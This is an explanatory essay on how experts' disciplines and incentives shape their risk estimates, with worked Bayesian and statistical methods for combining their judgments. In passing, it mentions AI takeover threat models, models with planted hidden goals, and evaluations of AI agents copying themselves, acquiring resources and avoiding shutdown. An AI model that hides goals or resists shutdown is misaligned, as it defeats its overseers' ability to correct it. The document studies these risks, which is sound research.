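The threshold model seemed most likely to 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members. The samples were large enough that chance can't plausibly explain the 22-point gap, but the threshold model was still the most popular answer in both groups. Barke and colleagues expected such differences to come from selection, the influence of peers and perhaps the organisations' interests, but their design can't separate these causes. Selection must have mattered a good deal, since the Union's members had chosen to join an advocacy organisation. The groups also differed in training. Engineers were the largest group at the laboratories, while the Union had far more life scientists.

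The scientists then said which model regulators should assume when setting safety standards. Although the groups disagreed about the science, about half of each (53% at the laboratories and 50% in the Union) chose a stricter model than the one they believed, and fewer than 1% chose a laxer one. Alignment researchers can also distinguish between what they expect and what they prepare for. Shah prepares for a kind of misalignment that he thinks probably won't happen, so a survey limited to which dangers deserve attention would give a misleading picture of what he expects.

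This is the only one of these disputes that a later review came close to settling. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the accumulated evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model. If the committee is right, at least 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members had picked the wrong model. But the committee was another panel of experts, and uncertainty remained. Critics of nuclear power had complained that the people nominated to the committee leaned towards relaxing safety standards. After some changes of membership, it still favoured a stricter model than most of the laboratory scientists did.

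### The cost of climate change

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 experts about the economic damage from global warming and found that natural scientists expected much more damage than mainstream economists did. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reproduce the estimates of the 18 who gave them. On average, the natural scientists expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to reduce world output by 13%, the environmental economists expected 6.6%, and the rest, mostly mainstream economists, expected 1.5%.

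The published answers don't show who belonged to which group. But each person gave six estimates, and only one combination of respondents reproduces all six averages for the natural scientists. The same is true of the environmental economists. These combinations show how many people were in each group and what they answered.

| Group | People | Individual best estimates of the loss | Published average |
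|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 5%, 21% | 13.0% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 1.5%, 1.9%, 16.3% | 6.6% |
| Others | 13 | 0% to 3% | 1.5% |

The well-known gap between disciplines depends on very few people. The two natural scientists differed by 16 points, more than any two group averages did. Without the one environmental economist who gave a high figure, that group's average falls to 1.7%, about the same as everyone else's.

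Some of the disagreement was about what to count as damage. Leaving aside the most extreme answers, Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected more damage tended to put a larger share of it outside the standard national accounts. Most species, for example, have no market price, so an ecologist and an economist could expect the same forests to die and still report very different losses.

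A much larger survey found a gap in the same direction. For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) asked several hundred experts how likely climate change was to cause large economic losses and how large a cut in emissions would avoid them. From their answers, he divided the losses that a large cut would avoid by the number of tons cut to get an average cost per ton of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' beliefs implied about $300 or more per ton, and economists' about $170. Both figures were far above the roughly $40 that the US government had been using, but the comparison is loose because the government's figure was for the harm done by one extra ton.

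Economists may also have become more worried over time. In the early 1990s, Nordhaus used his economic model to recommend a carbon tax of only about $5 per ton of carbon. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed economists and received 738 replies, from only 34% of those invited. Respondents widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century were likely to justify the costs. But they were also optimistic that clean technology would be affordable, so their support for net zero doesn't necessarily show that they expected more damage than earlier economists did.

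None of these surveys followed people from before they chose a discipline, so they can't show whether economics attracts people who worry less about the climate or teaches them to worry less. No one can check the forecasts for 2090 yet. If governments cut emissions enough to prevent 3°C of warming, no one will observe the damage the experts estimated it would cause. A forecast of an AI catastrophe has the same problem if it persuades people to prevent the catastrophe.

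### Do beliefs affect research results?

These studies all measured opinions. It would be more worrying if researchers' beliefs affected their findings, because other people treat findings as evidence. Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for this effect in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. In their experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their positions on immigration policy. The teams then all used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes.

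Research teams that chose their own methods to estimate how immigration affects support for social programmes produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a working-paper version of their study, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau report that teams of pro-immigration researchers tended to find that immigration increased support, while anti-immigration teams found more negative effects. Other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction.

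This design has two advantages over a survey. The researchers gave their opinions before the analysis, so the analysis can't have caused the opinions. They also had identical data, so they weren't reacting to different evidence. But nobody assigned opinions at random. People with different politics may have trained in different disciplines and learned different methods, and that training could explain both their opinions and their results.

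The finding may not be reliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the effect to a coding error that had excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A small effect could still exist, but the experiment is much weaker evidence for it than it first appeared. It also can't show which teams were right, because the true effect of immigration in these data is unknown.

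AI researchers could run a version of this experiment that has a right answer. In the exercise that Amodei described, one team gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Organisers could record each team's threat model beforehand and plant hidden goals in only some of the models. This would show whether teams that fear hidden goals find more of the real ones, report more that don't exist, or both.

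### How incentives differ in AI

A chemical company loses money if people believe its product causes cancer, so it benefits from low estimates of the risk. AI companies also sell the technology their researchers assess, and high risk estimates could bring lawsuits and regulation. But they may also benefit from talk of danger, because an AI that could take over the world would seem very capable. Safety researchers may benefit from high estimates.

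Many people have both interests. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic works for a company that sells AI models, on a team that exists partly because those models might be dangerous. The most comfortable opinion for that researcher is that the danger is serious but the team's research can deal with it. Amodei's essay on interpretability comes close to this opinion, though he may well have good reasons for it. Nanda's doubts about interpretability were less convenient for him as head of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, Christiano gave warnings of a takeover that were inconvenient for OpenAI, whose nonprofit board he had joined that September.

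The little available evidence suggests that AI experts divide differently from toxicologists. On the cancer statement, American academics agreed with government toxicologists, while industry toxicologists differed from both. In Field's survey of AI experts, safety researchers differed from both academics and industry, though very few safety researchers answered. Selection could produce this pattern, because people often enter AI safety out of fear of AI, while probably few become toxicologists out of fear of chemicals.

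The size of a gap in one field is a poor guide to its size in another. Even within toxicology, the gap between university and industry toxicologists was nearly three times as large in America as in Britain, on the same statement. Whether government scientists agree with academics also varies. American toxicologists in government were about as worried as academics by evidence of cancer in animals, but scientists at federal organisations saw less nuclear risk than scientists at universities. What a government body does may matter more than its being part of the government. Staff at an institute that tests AI models and at a defence ministry that buys them could therefore judge risk differently too.

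Most of these studies also measured how dangerous respondents thought one thing was, while alignment researchers often agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how it would cause a disaster. Only the radiation study included a question about the mechanism, and the most popular answer was the same in both groups.

Still, all these surveys found differences by discipline or employer, so it would be surprising if AI researchers showed none. Field compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry as separate groups, although a safety researcher at an AI company could belong to two of them. If future surveys recorded each respondent's field and employer separately, as Barke and Jenkins-Smith did, they could show whether interpretability researchers at companies are less worried than those at universities and nonprofits.

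## Does debate between the camps bring their estimates together?

Debate seems to bring the estimates only slightly closer together. In 2022, experts and superforecasters debated dangers to humanity for months, and at the end the AI experts still rated extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. A smaller group debated AI alone for eight weeks in 2023, with much the same result. Alignment researchers who debate each other also still disagree on many points, even within a single team.

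### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 who worked on AI, 12 on nuclear risks and 12 on biological risks. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the tournament's four stages in *#200*, a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

1. Each person made forecasts alone and explained them.
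2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised its own again.

Participants could earn money by being persuasive or by being accurate. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set aside money for bonuses based on a scoring rule under which people do best by giving their honest probabilities.

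A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate people, so for the longest-range questions the organisers asked participants for their own forecasts and rewarded them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, there is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make good short-range forecasts. It is unclear whether they make good long-range ones.

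The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
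| Natural events, such as asteroid impacts, cause extinction | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI experts lowered their median estimate of AI extinction risk from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. This narrowed the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but if the two sides had been persuading each other, the superforecasters' estimate should have risen. Karger thought the experts might have been reacting to news at the time, as more people began to pay attention to AI safety.

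Dropouts make the change harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes of belief, but doubted that it had distorted the final estimates much, because the people who left seemed unlikely to have changed their forecasts substantially anyway.

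The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about human extinction. The organisers had contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their own professional contacts to pass on the invitation. Karger called the result a convenience sample.

People may also have selected themselves in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. So the gap between all AI experts and all superforecasters could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

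### People who fear AI also fear nuclear war

AI experts and nuclear weapons experts both put the probability of extinction at seven to eight times the superforecasters' estimates. Superforecasters differ from experts in many ways besides their field, so this difference may have other causes, though it resembles the own-field gap. It is cleaner to compare experts in different fields on the same question, such as AI experts and nuclear experts on the danger from AI.

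In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This is indirect evidence that people's fields are not the only thing that raises their estimates. If they were, AI experts would give high estimates for AI and ordinary ones for nuclear war, and nuclear experts would do the reverse, so experts who gave a higher estimate for one danger would tend to give a lower estimate for the other.

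Karger favors the explanation that people disagree about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks governments respond badly to new dangers has a reason to worry about all three. On this view, both a person's general outlook and their field affect their estimates. Someone who already thinks the world is fragile might even choose a career studying how it could end.

The estimates may also be correlated because the dangers themselves are connected, as better AI could help someone make a biological weapon or destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Recruitment could have contributed too. If many experts came from a community that worries about all these dangers and few superforecasters did, the estimates would be correlated across the whole tournament even if they were unrelated within each group.

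Some people may also use larger numbers for unlikely events. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and the median fell to one in 30 million. They hadn't tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who are probably more used to small probabilities. A habit of using large numbers also can't fully explain the disagreement, because the experts and superforecasters agreed closely about asteroids and other natural causes, where they had historical data.

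The organisers kept questions about pathogen risk out of the main tournament because their funders feared the discussions could spread dangerous information. Participants answered them in a survey afterwards, so the correlation with biological risk can't have come from teams debating those questions.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

Critics of the tournament thought the participants had covered too many subjects to engage properly with any of them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants.

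The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so a gap of about 20 points remained. Even the concerned group's small change may have had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

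The participants also predicted how dozens of possible events would change their estimates. One of the best questions for bringing those estimates together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points.

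There is a mathematical reason why such questions promise so little. Anyone who expected future evidence to make them more worried on average should already be more worried. Suppose a person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks there is a 20% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability. If that result would raise their estimate to 45%, the opposite result has to lower it to 20%, because

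0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25%

If a sceptic also gives the dangerous result a 20% chance, neither expects their estimate to change on average, so the expected gap stays the same. We can expect answering the question to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely the result is.

The two sides disagreed about the METR question. Sceptics gave the dangerous finding about a 1% chance. But Karger said that if it came true, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to only 1%, still far from the concerned group's. METR's 2026 conclusion that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments partly matches such a finding.

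These calculations cover one question at a time. Several alarming or reassuring events together might change people's minds much more, and people may be bad at predicting how they will react.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have at least one of several very bad effects in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

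Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe drop in human wellbeing, so some of the agreement may come from this broader definition rather than the longer period.

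People who disagree about the odds can also agree about what to do. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% risk was already high.

Neither project directly tested whether people can agree on a threat model. Participants mainly estimated how likely AI was to cause a disaster, and the institute noted that members of each group disagreed among themselves about which AI dangers were most likely.

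### Debates among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have argued about threat models in more detail, though without such careful measurement. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and others. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could plan well enough to save the world, that ability would also make it dangerous. Ngo thought AI might become very useful for research before it pursued large-scale goals of its own.

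Ngo and Yudkowsky soon began to disagree about what counts as a good argument. Ngo wanted to know which predictions Yudkowsky's general theory of goal-seeking had got right in advance. Yudkowsky thought people had to work through many examples before they could understand the theory. More facts about current AI systems would not necessarily have helped, because the two disagreed about how far to trust an abstract theory.

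Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden leaps. They struggled to find a near-term event on which their views clearly differed, but they did forecast whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

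AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On this question alone, someone who had considered both men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one (16 ÷ 8). That is a modest change, and the result is weak evidence about whether powerful AI will be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that the tournament's AI experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, about the same as Christiano, and its superforecasters 2.3%, lower than either man.

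Christiano has since come to expect a faster catastrophe, as Yudkowsky did. But the main reason Christiano gave in 2026 was that AI may soon automate AI research, so there is little sign that the debate changed his mind.

The DeepMind alignment team found large disagreements among its own members. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of more than 40 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and eight members of the team rated how much they agreed with each. They largely agreed that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training can produce an AI with a different goal from the intended one. Most rejected Yudkowsky's claim that safety requires a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a small group to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building dangerous AGI and whether people could check the plans of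 a very powerful system.

The ratings don't capture some of the disagreement, because people often accepted an argument as worded but differed about how much danger it implied. The team still published its shared threat model later that year. Researchers can therefore work together and accept the same broad story while disagreeing about many of the arguments behind it. Eight people from one team can't show how common this is, but these eight held different beliefs despite sharing an employer and a field.

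### Attachment, assumptions and format

The tournament's organisers suspect that the two sides stayed apart because people were attached to their existing beliefs and looked for evidence to confirm them, since the right answers would not be known for decades (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). In support, they found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long-term danger.

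That pattern fits attachment, but sincere beliefs could also produce part of it. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily until it can speed up its own development would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

Different background assumptions explain the 2023 results at least as well. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, much as Yudkowsky was in his debate with Ngo.

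A person's work may encourage such assumptions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where predicting little change is often right. On the first 38 of the tournament's short-range questions to be resolved, a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters. Alignment researchers have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, so they get more practice with long theoretical arguments. But people who already think in these ways may also be drawn to these jobs.

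The resolved questions haven't given either side a strong reason to defer to the other. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Yet across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

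Several participants blamed the tournament's format. One said that by the time experts and superforecasters began to talk, people had been working for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another had never had a productive disagreement in a comment thread and wanted to arrange calls. A third spent about 90 minutes on one early forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback and felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One participant wondered whether starting experts and superforecasters on separate teams had made both groups more stubborn.

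Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one unproductive exchange, an expert cited Toby Ord's risk estimates, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinions.

The 2023 project fixed several of these problems by using smaller groups, a single subject and video calls, but the two sides still barely changed their estimates. Poor format is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although the organisers had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly, which made agreement harder to reach.

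The participants' answers also suggest that debating opponents may be the wrong way to change people's minds. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would become more or less worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people would suspect important new evidence if someone they trust changed their mind, but people might also just want to agree with their friends.

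## How should expert judgments be combined when field and opinion go together?

Readers should ask how likely each expert would have been to give the same answer if it were wrong. They should also give experts who share a field less weight than the same number of independent experts. Neither step shows whether insiders overrate a danger or outsiders underrate it. Testing both groups on questions with known answers would help, but nobody can test judgments about human extinction this way.

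### What one warning is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI systems will hide dangerous goals. Maya, an interpretability researcher, then warns that they will. Researchers like Maya give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real. Because the warning also suits their work, they give it 60% of the time when the danger isn't real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the reader a new estimate of

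(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

Leo warns just as often when the danger is real, but only 20% of the time when it isn't. His warning would raise the estimate to

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 53%

Maya and Leo give the same warning and are equally good at noticing a real danger. Leo's warning changes the reader's belief more because he raises fewer false alarms.

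The same numbers show why a statement against the speaker's interest counts for more. Maya would say there is no danger 10% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, so hearing her say it lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 6%. Her reassurance divides the odds of danger by four, while her warning multiplied them by only 1.5. By the same reasoning, Nanda's doubts about interpretability should move a reader more than his praise for it.

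A neutral opinion can still be stronger evidence than an admission from someone with a stake. Leo's reassurance would divide the odds of danger by eight, while Maya's would divide them by four. Hers would be stronger than his only if she almost never missed a real danger. If she warned of 98% of real dangers, her reassurance would divide the odds by 20.

Voters seem to reason similarly about newspapers. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements of Democrats had less influence when they came from left-leaning papers, as did endorsements of Republicans from right-leaning papers. According to a summary by Brown University (2011), the researchers gave the *Chicago Sun-Times* a 58% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000. It endorsed George W. Bush, and about 3% of its readers switched to him. The *New York Times*' endorsement of Gore moved less than 1% of its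 readers, though many of them may already have supported him.

Alignment researchers have no long public record comparable to newspapers' endorsements. The 60% and 20% figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. A critic who dislikes a field could assume that its members always warn of danger and ignore them for that reason. Readers can guard against this by choosing the false-alarm rate before hearing the statement and by applying the same suspicion to people who gain from playing the danger down.

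It can also be unclear which opinion would serve a speaker's interests. Christiano's 2026 warnings of an AI takeover were awkward for OpenAI, but they suited his reputation, since he had written about AI takeover for years.

### When the argument matters more than the speaker

When the reader applies Bayes' rule to Maya's opinion, they consider only how often she would give that opinion, not her reasons for it. If she explains why she expects hidden goals, the reader can examine the explanation, and a sound explanation is sound even if her career depends on it.

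Kosoy gives the example of an agent facing two doors, one of which leads to permanent failure. Anyone can check that no learning method does well in every such world. A reader who has checked this doesn't need to know that Kosoy works on agent foundations, and shouldn't become more confident because Kosoy believes it, since that would count the same evidence twice.

Readers don't need to rely on an expert's word when they can follow the argument and check its premises, or when capable people with the opposite interest have done so. The expert's word still matters when a premise depends on experience that the reader lacks. Shah, for example, doubts that companies will ever train AI systems by trial and error on year-long tasks. An outsider can see why his conclusion follows from that premise, but can't easily judge the premise itself. It makes sense to check the logic directly and, because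 Shah works at Google DeepMind, to give his word less weight only on the premise.

Checking each argument separately can still mislead, because a motivated person may give only sound arguments but omit those for the other side. A governance researcher who has spent years studying coups may know ten sound reasons to fear them and never have looked for reasons not to. The remedy is to read someone whose work gives them a reason to disagree. This takes time, and on most questions most readers will have to rely partly on testimony, often from many people.

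### Weighting people or weighting fields

Suppose 60 experts estimate the chance of a misaligned AI takeover. The 45 technical researchers average 30% and the 15 governance researchers average 15%. If every person counts equally, the result is

(45 × 30% + 15 × 15%) ÷ 60 = 26.25%

If each field counts equally, it is (30% + 15%) ÷ 2 = 22.5%.

Counting people equally makes sense if each person's errors are unrelated to their colleagues' errors. But it also lets the number of jobs in a field affect the answer. If a donor paid for 45 more technical researchers with the same opinions as the existing ones, the average would rise to about 27.9%, even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

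Counting fields equally makes sense if members of a field mostly repeat a shared view, so that 45 people provide little more information than 15. But the result also depends on how the organisers define a field, even if no one's estimate changes. If they split the technical researchers into interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations, and each of these averages 30%, the equal-field result is (30% + 30% + 30% + 15%) ÷ 4 = 26.25%, the same as counting people equally.

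The choice matters more when researchers rate their own field's danger higher. For example, the same 60 people might rate a technical danger and a governance danger, with researchers in each field giving their own field's danger 15% and the other's 10%. Counting people equally gives averages of 13.75% for the technical danger and 11.25% for the governance danger, which differ only because more technical researchers answered. Counting fields equally gives 12.5% for both.

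### How many opinions are there?

If ten researchers like Maya gave independent warnings, the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 94% under Bayes' rule. If nine of them were only repeating the tenth, it should stay at 27%, the estimate after a single warning. Real colleagues are partly independent, so the estimate should be somewhere between these two figures.

Statisticians have a formula for this, which they developed for studies that sample people in groups. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain it using seminar groups, whose members tend to get similar exam grades because they share a teacher. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent people who would give equally precise results, is

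n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation within groups. If r is 0, knowing a person's group says nothing about their answer. If r is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer. Sixty experts in four fields of 15, with r = 0.2, count as

60 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.2) = 60 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 16 people

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is then about 5 points, compared with 2.6 points for 60 independent people.

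Recruiting more people from the same four fields hardly helps. With r = 0.2, even 600 experts from those fields would count as fewer than 20 independent experts, while sixty experts spread over twelve fields of five would count as about 33. A survey organiser with a limited budget should therefore add new fields before recruiting more people from fields already included.

The result depends heavily on r. In teaching programmes, r typically lies between 0.01 and 0.10, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The 5-point gap Alexander reported in the 2020 scenario survey would correspond to an r of roughly 0.05, though that estimate comes from only two groups. With r = 0.05, the 60 experts count as about 35. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also concludes that the combined judgment is quite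 sensitive to dependence between the sources.

The correlation also allows a compromise between counting people and counting fields. With r = 0.2, the 45 technical researchers count as about 4.6 independent people and the 15 governance researchers as about 3.9. Weighting the fields by these numbers gives 23%, close to the equal-field result. But the survey then contains only about 8.5 independent opinions, so its standard error is about 7 points if individual answers again have a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of weights changes the result by less than 4 points and matters less than the fact that the survey covers only two fields.

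Field may not be the right way to group experts. The sharpest divide in Bensinger's 2021 survey was between MIRI and everyone else, so a reader who grouped respondents only by field would have missed it. People who trained with the same mentor might form another group.

A survey also can't reveal an error that all the groups share. Because r comes from comparing groups, it looks small when they all agree, even if they agree because they read the same mistaken essay. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%. The commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number while the superforecasters were more willing to depart from it. If both groups had stayed close to it, their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

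When experts share errors, consulting more of them may add little information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be "remarkably low". If the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation r, the limit is 1 ÷ r. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If the managers' errors were that closely correlated, any number of managers would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

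Asking the same experts in a different way can also provide new information. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. They studied a narrow statistical task, but the approach would be easy to try in AI surveys. An expert could first estimate the probability of takeover directly, then estimate the probability of each step in an argument like Carlsmith's and multiply the results.

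### The limits of correcting for an own-field gap

A statistician could estimate the own-field gap and subtract it by modeling each answer as the sum of four parts: how likely the scenario is, the general tendency of the respondent's field to give high or low numbers, an extra amount if the scenario belongs to that field, and individual variation. With enough respondents, the model would measure the gap precisely, but it couldn't measure how close any answer is to the truth.

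Suppose again that each field gives its own scenario 15% and the other's 10%. If the correct figure is t, insiders are too high by a, and outsiders are too low by b, then

15% = t + a  and  10% = t − b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a + b = 5 points. The survey determines the sum but not the two parts.

| Insiders too high by | Outsiders too low by | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
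| 5 points | 0 | 10% |
| 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 12.5% |
| 0 | 5 points | 15% |

All three rows fit the answers perfectly, so even a survey of a million people wouldn't show which is right. Someone who thinks researchers exaggerate to win funding will prefer 10%, while someone who thinks outsiders haven't read the evidence will prefer 15%. Taking the midpoint also requires an assumption, which is that the two groups are equally wrong.

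Even the range from 10% to 15% assumes that the correct figure lies between the two groups' estimates. If everyone in alignment overrates AI dangers because the field attracts worried people, the correct figure could be 5% for both scenarios, and if everyone is complacent, it could be 25%.

Only evidence beyond the forecasts themselves can settle whose estimates are off. In an experiment with goals planted in AI models, for instance, false alarms from interpretability researchers would suggest that insiders' estimates are too high, and planted goals that other researchers missed would suggest that outsiders' estimates are too low. Readers would still have to decide how far either result applies to a forecast of catastrophe.

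### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding which experts to trust. Organisers ask each expert to estimate quantities in their field whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The method scores experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is how well their stated confidence matches the results, so a person whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time scores badly. Informativeness is how narrow their ranges are, which matters because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. The organisers multiply the two scores and use the product to weight each expert's answers to the questions under study.

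*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, whom organisers had chosen for their expertise in subjects such as ice sheets, volcanoes and food poisoning. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test because their answers fitted their stated confidence too poorly for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

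Cooke and colleagues compared weighting schemes by setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain was mainly in informativeness, and statistical accuracy was slightly worse.

They also tested whether some experts had just been lucky. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which should make little difference if the experts are equally skilled. The panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone should have produced two or three.

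Cooke has an interest in these results because he invented the method, but the data are public, so other people can check them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, an earlier review, notes that true out-of-sample validation is rarely possible. The method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can usually test the weights only on more questions with known answers.

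Much of the improvement came from the simpler step of combining experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging medians produced errors about 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore added a fairly small improvement (1.65 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 1.13) to what organisers could get by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

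Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can also mislead. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the result is 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities.

Averaging can make sense when experts estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. After the 2023 debate, the sceptics still gave an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the concerned group gave it 20%. The average, about 10%, is reasonable for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, even though few of the participants would accept it. But reporting only the average hides the disagreement, which a reader may need to know about.

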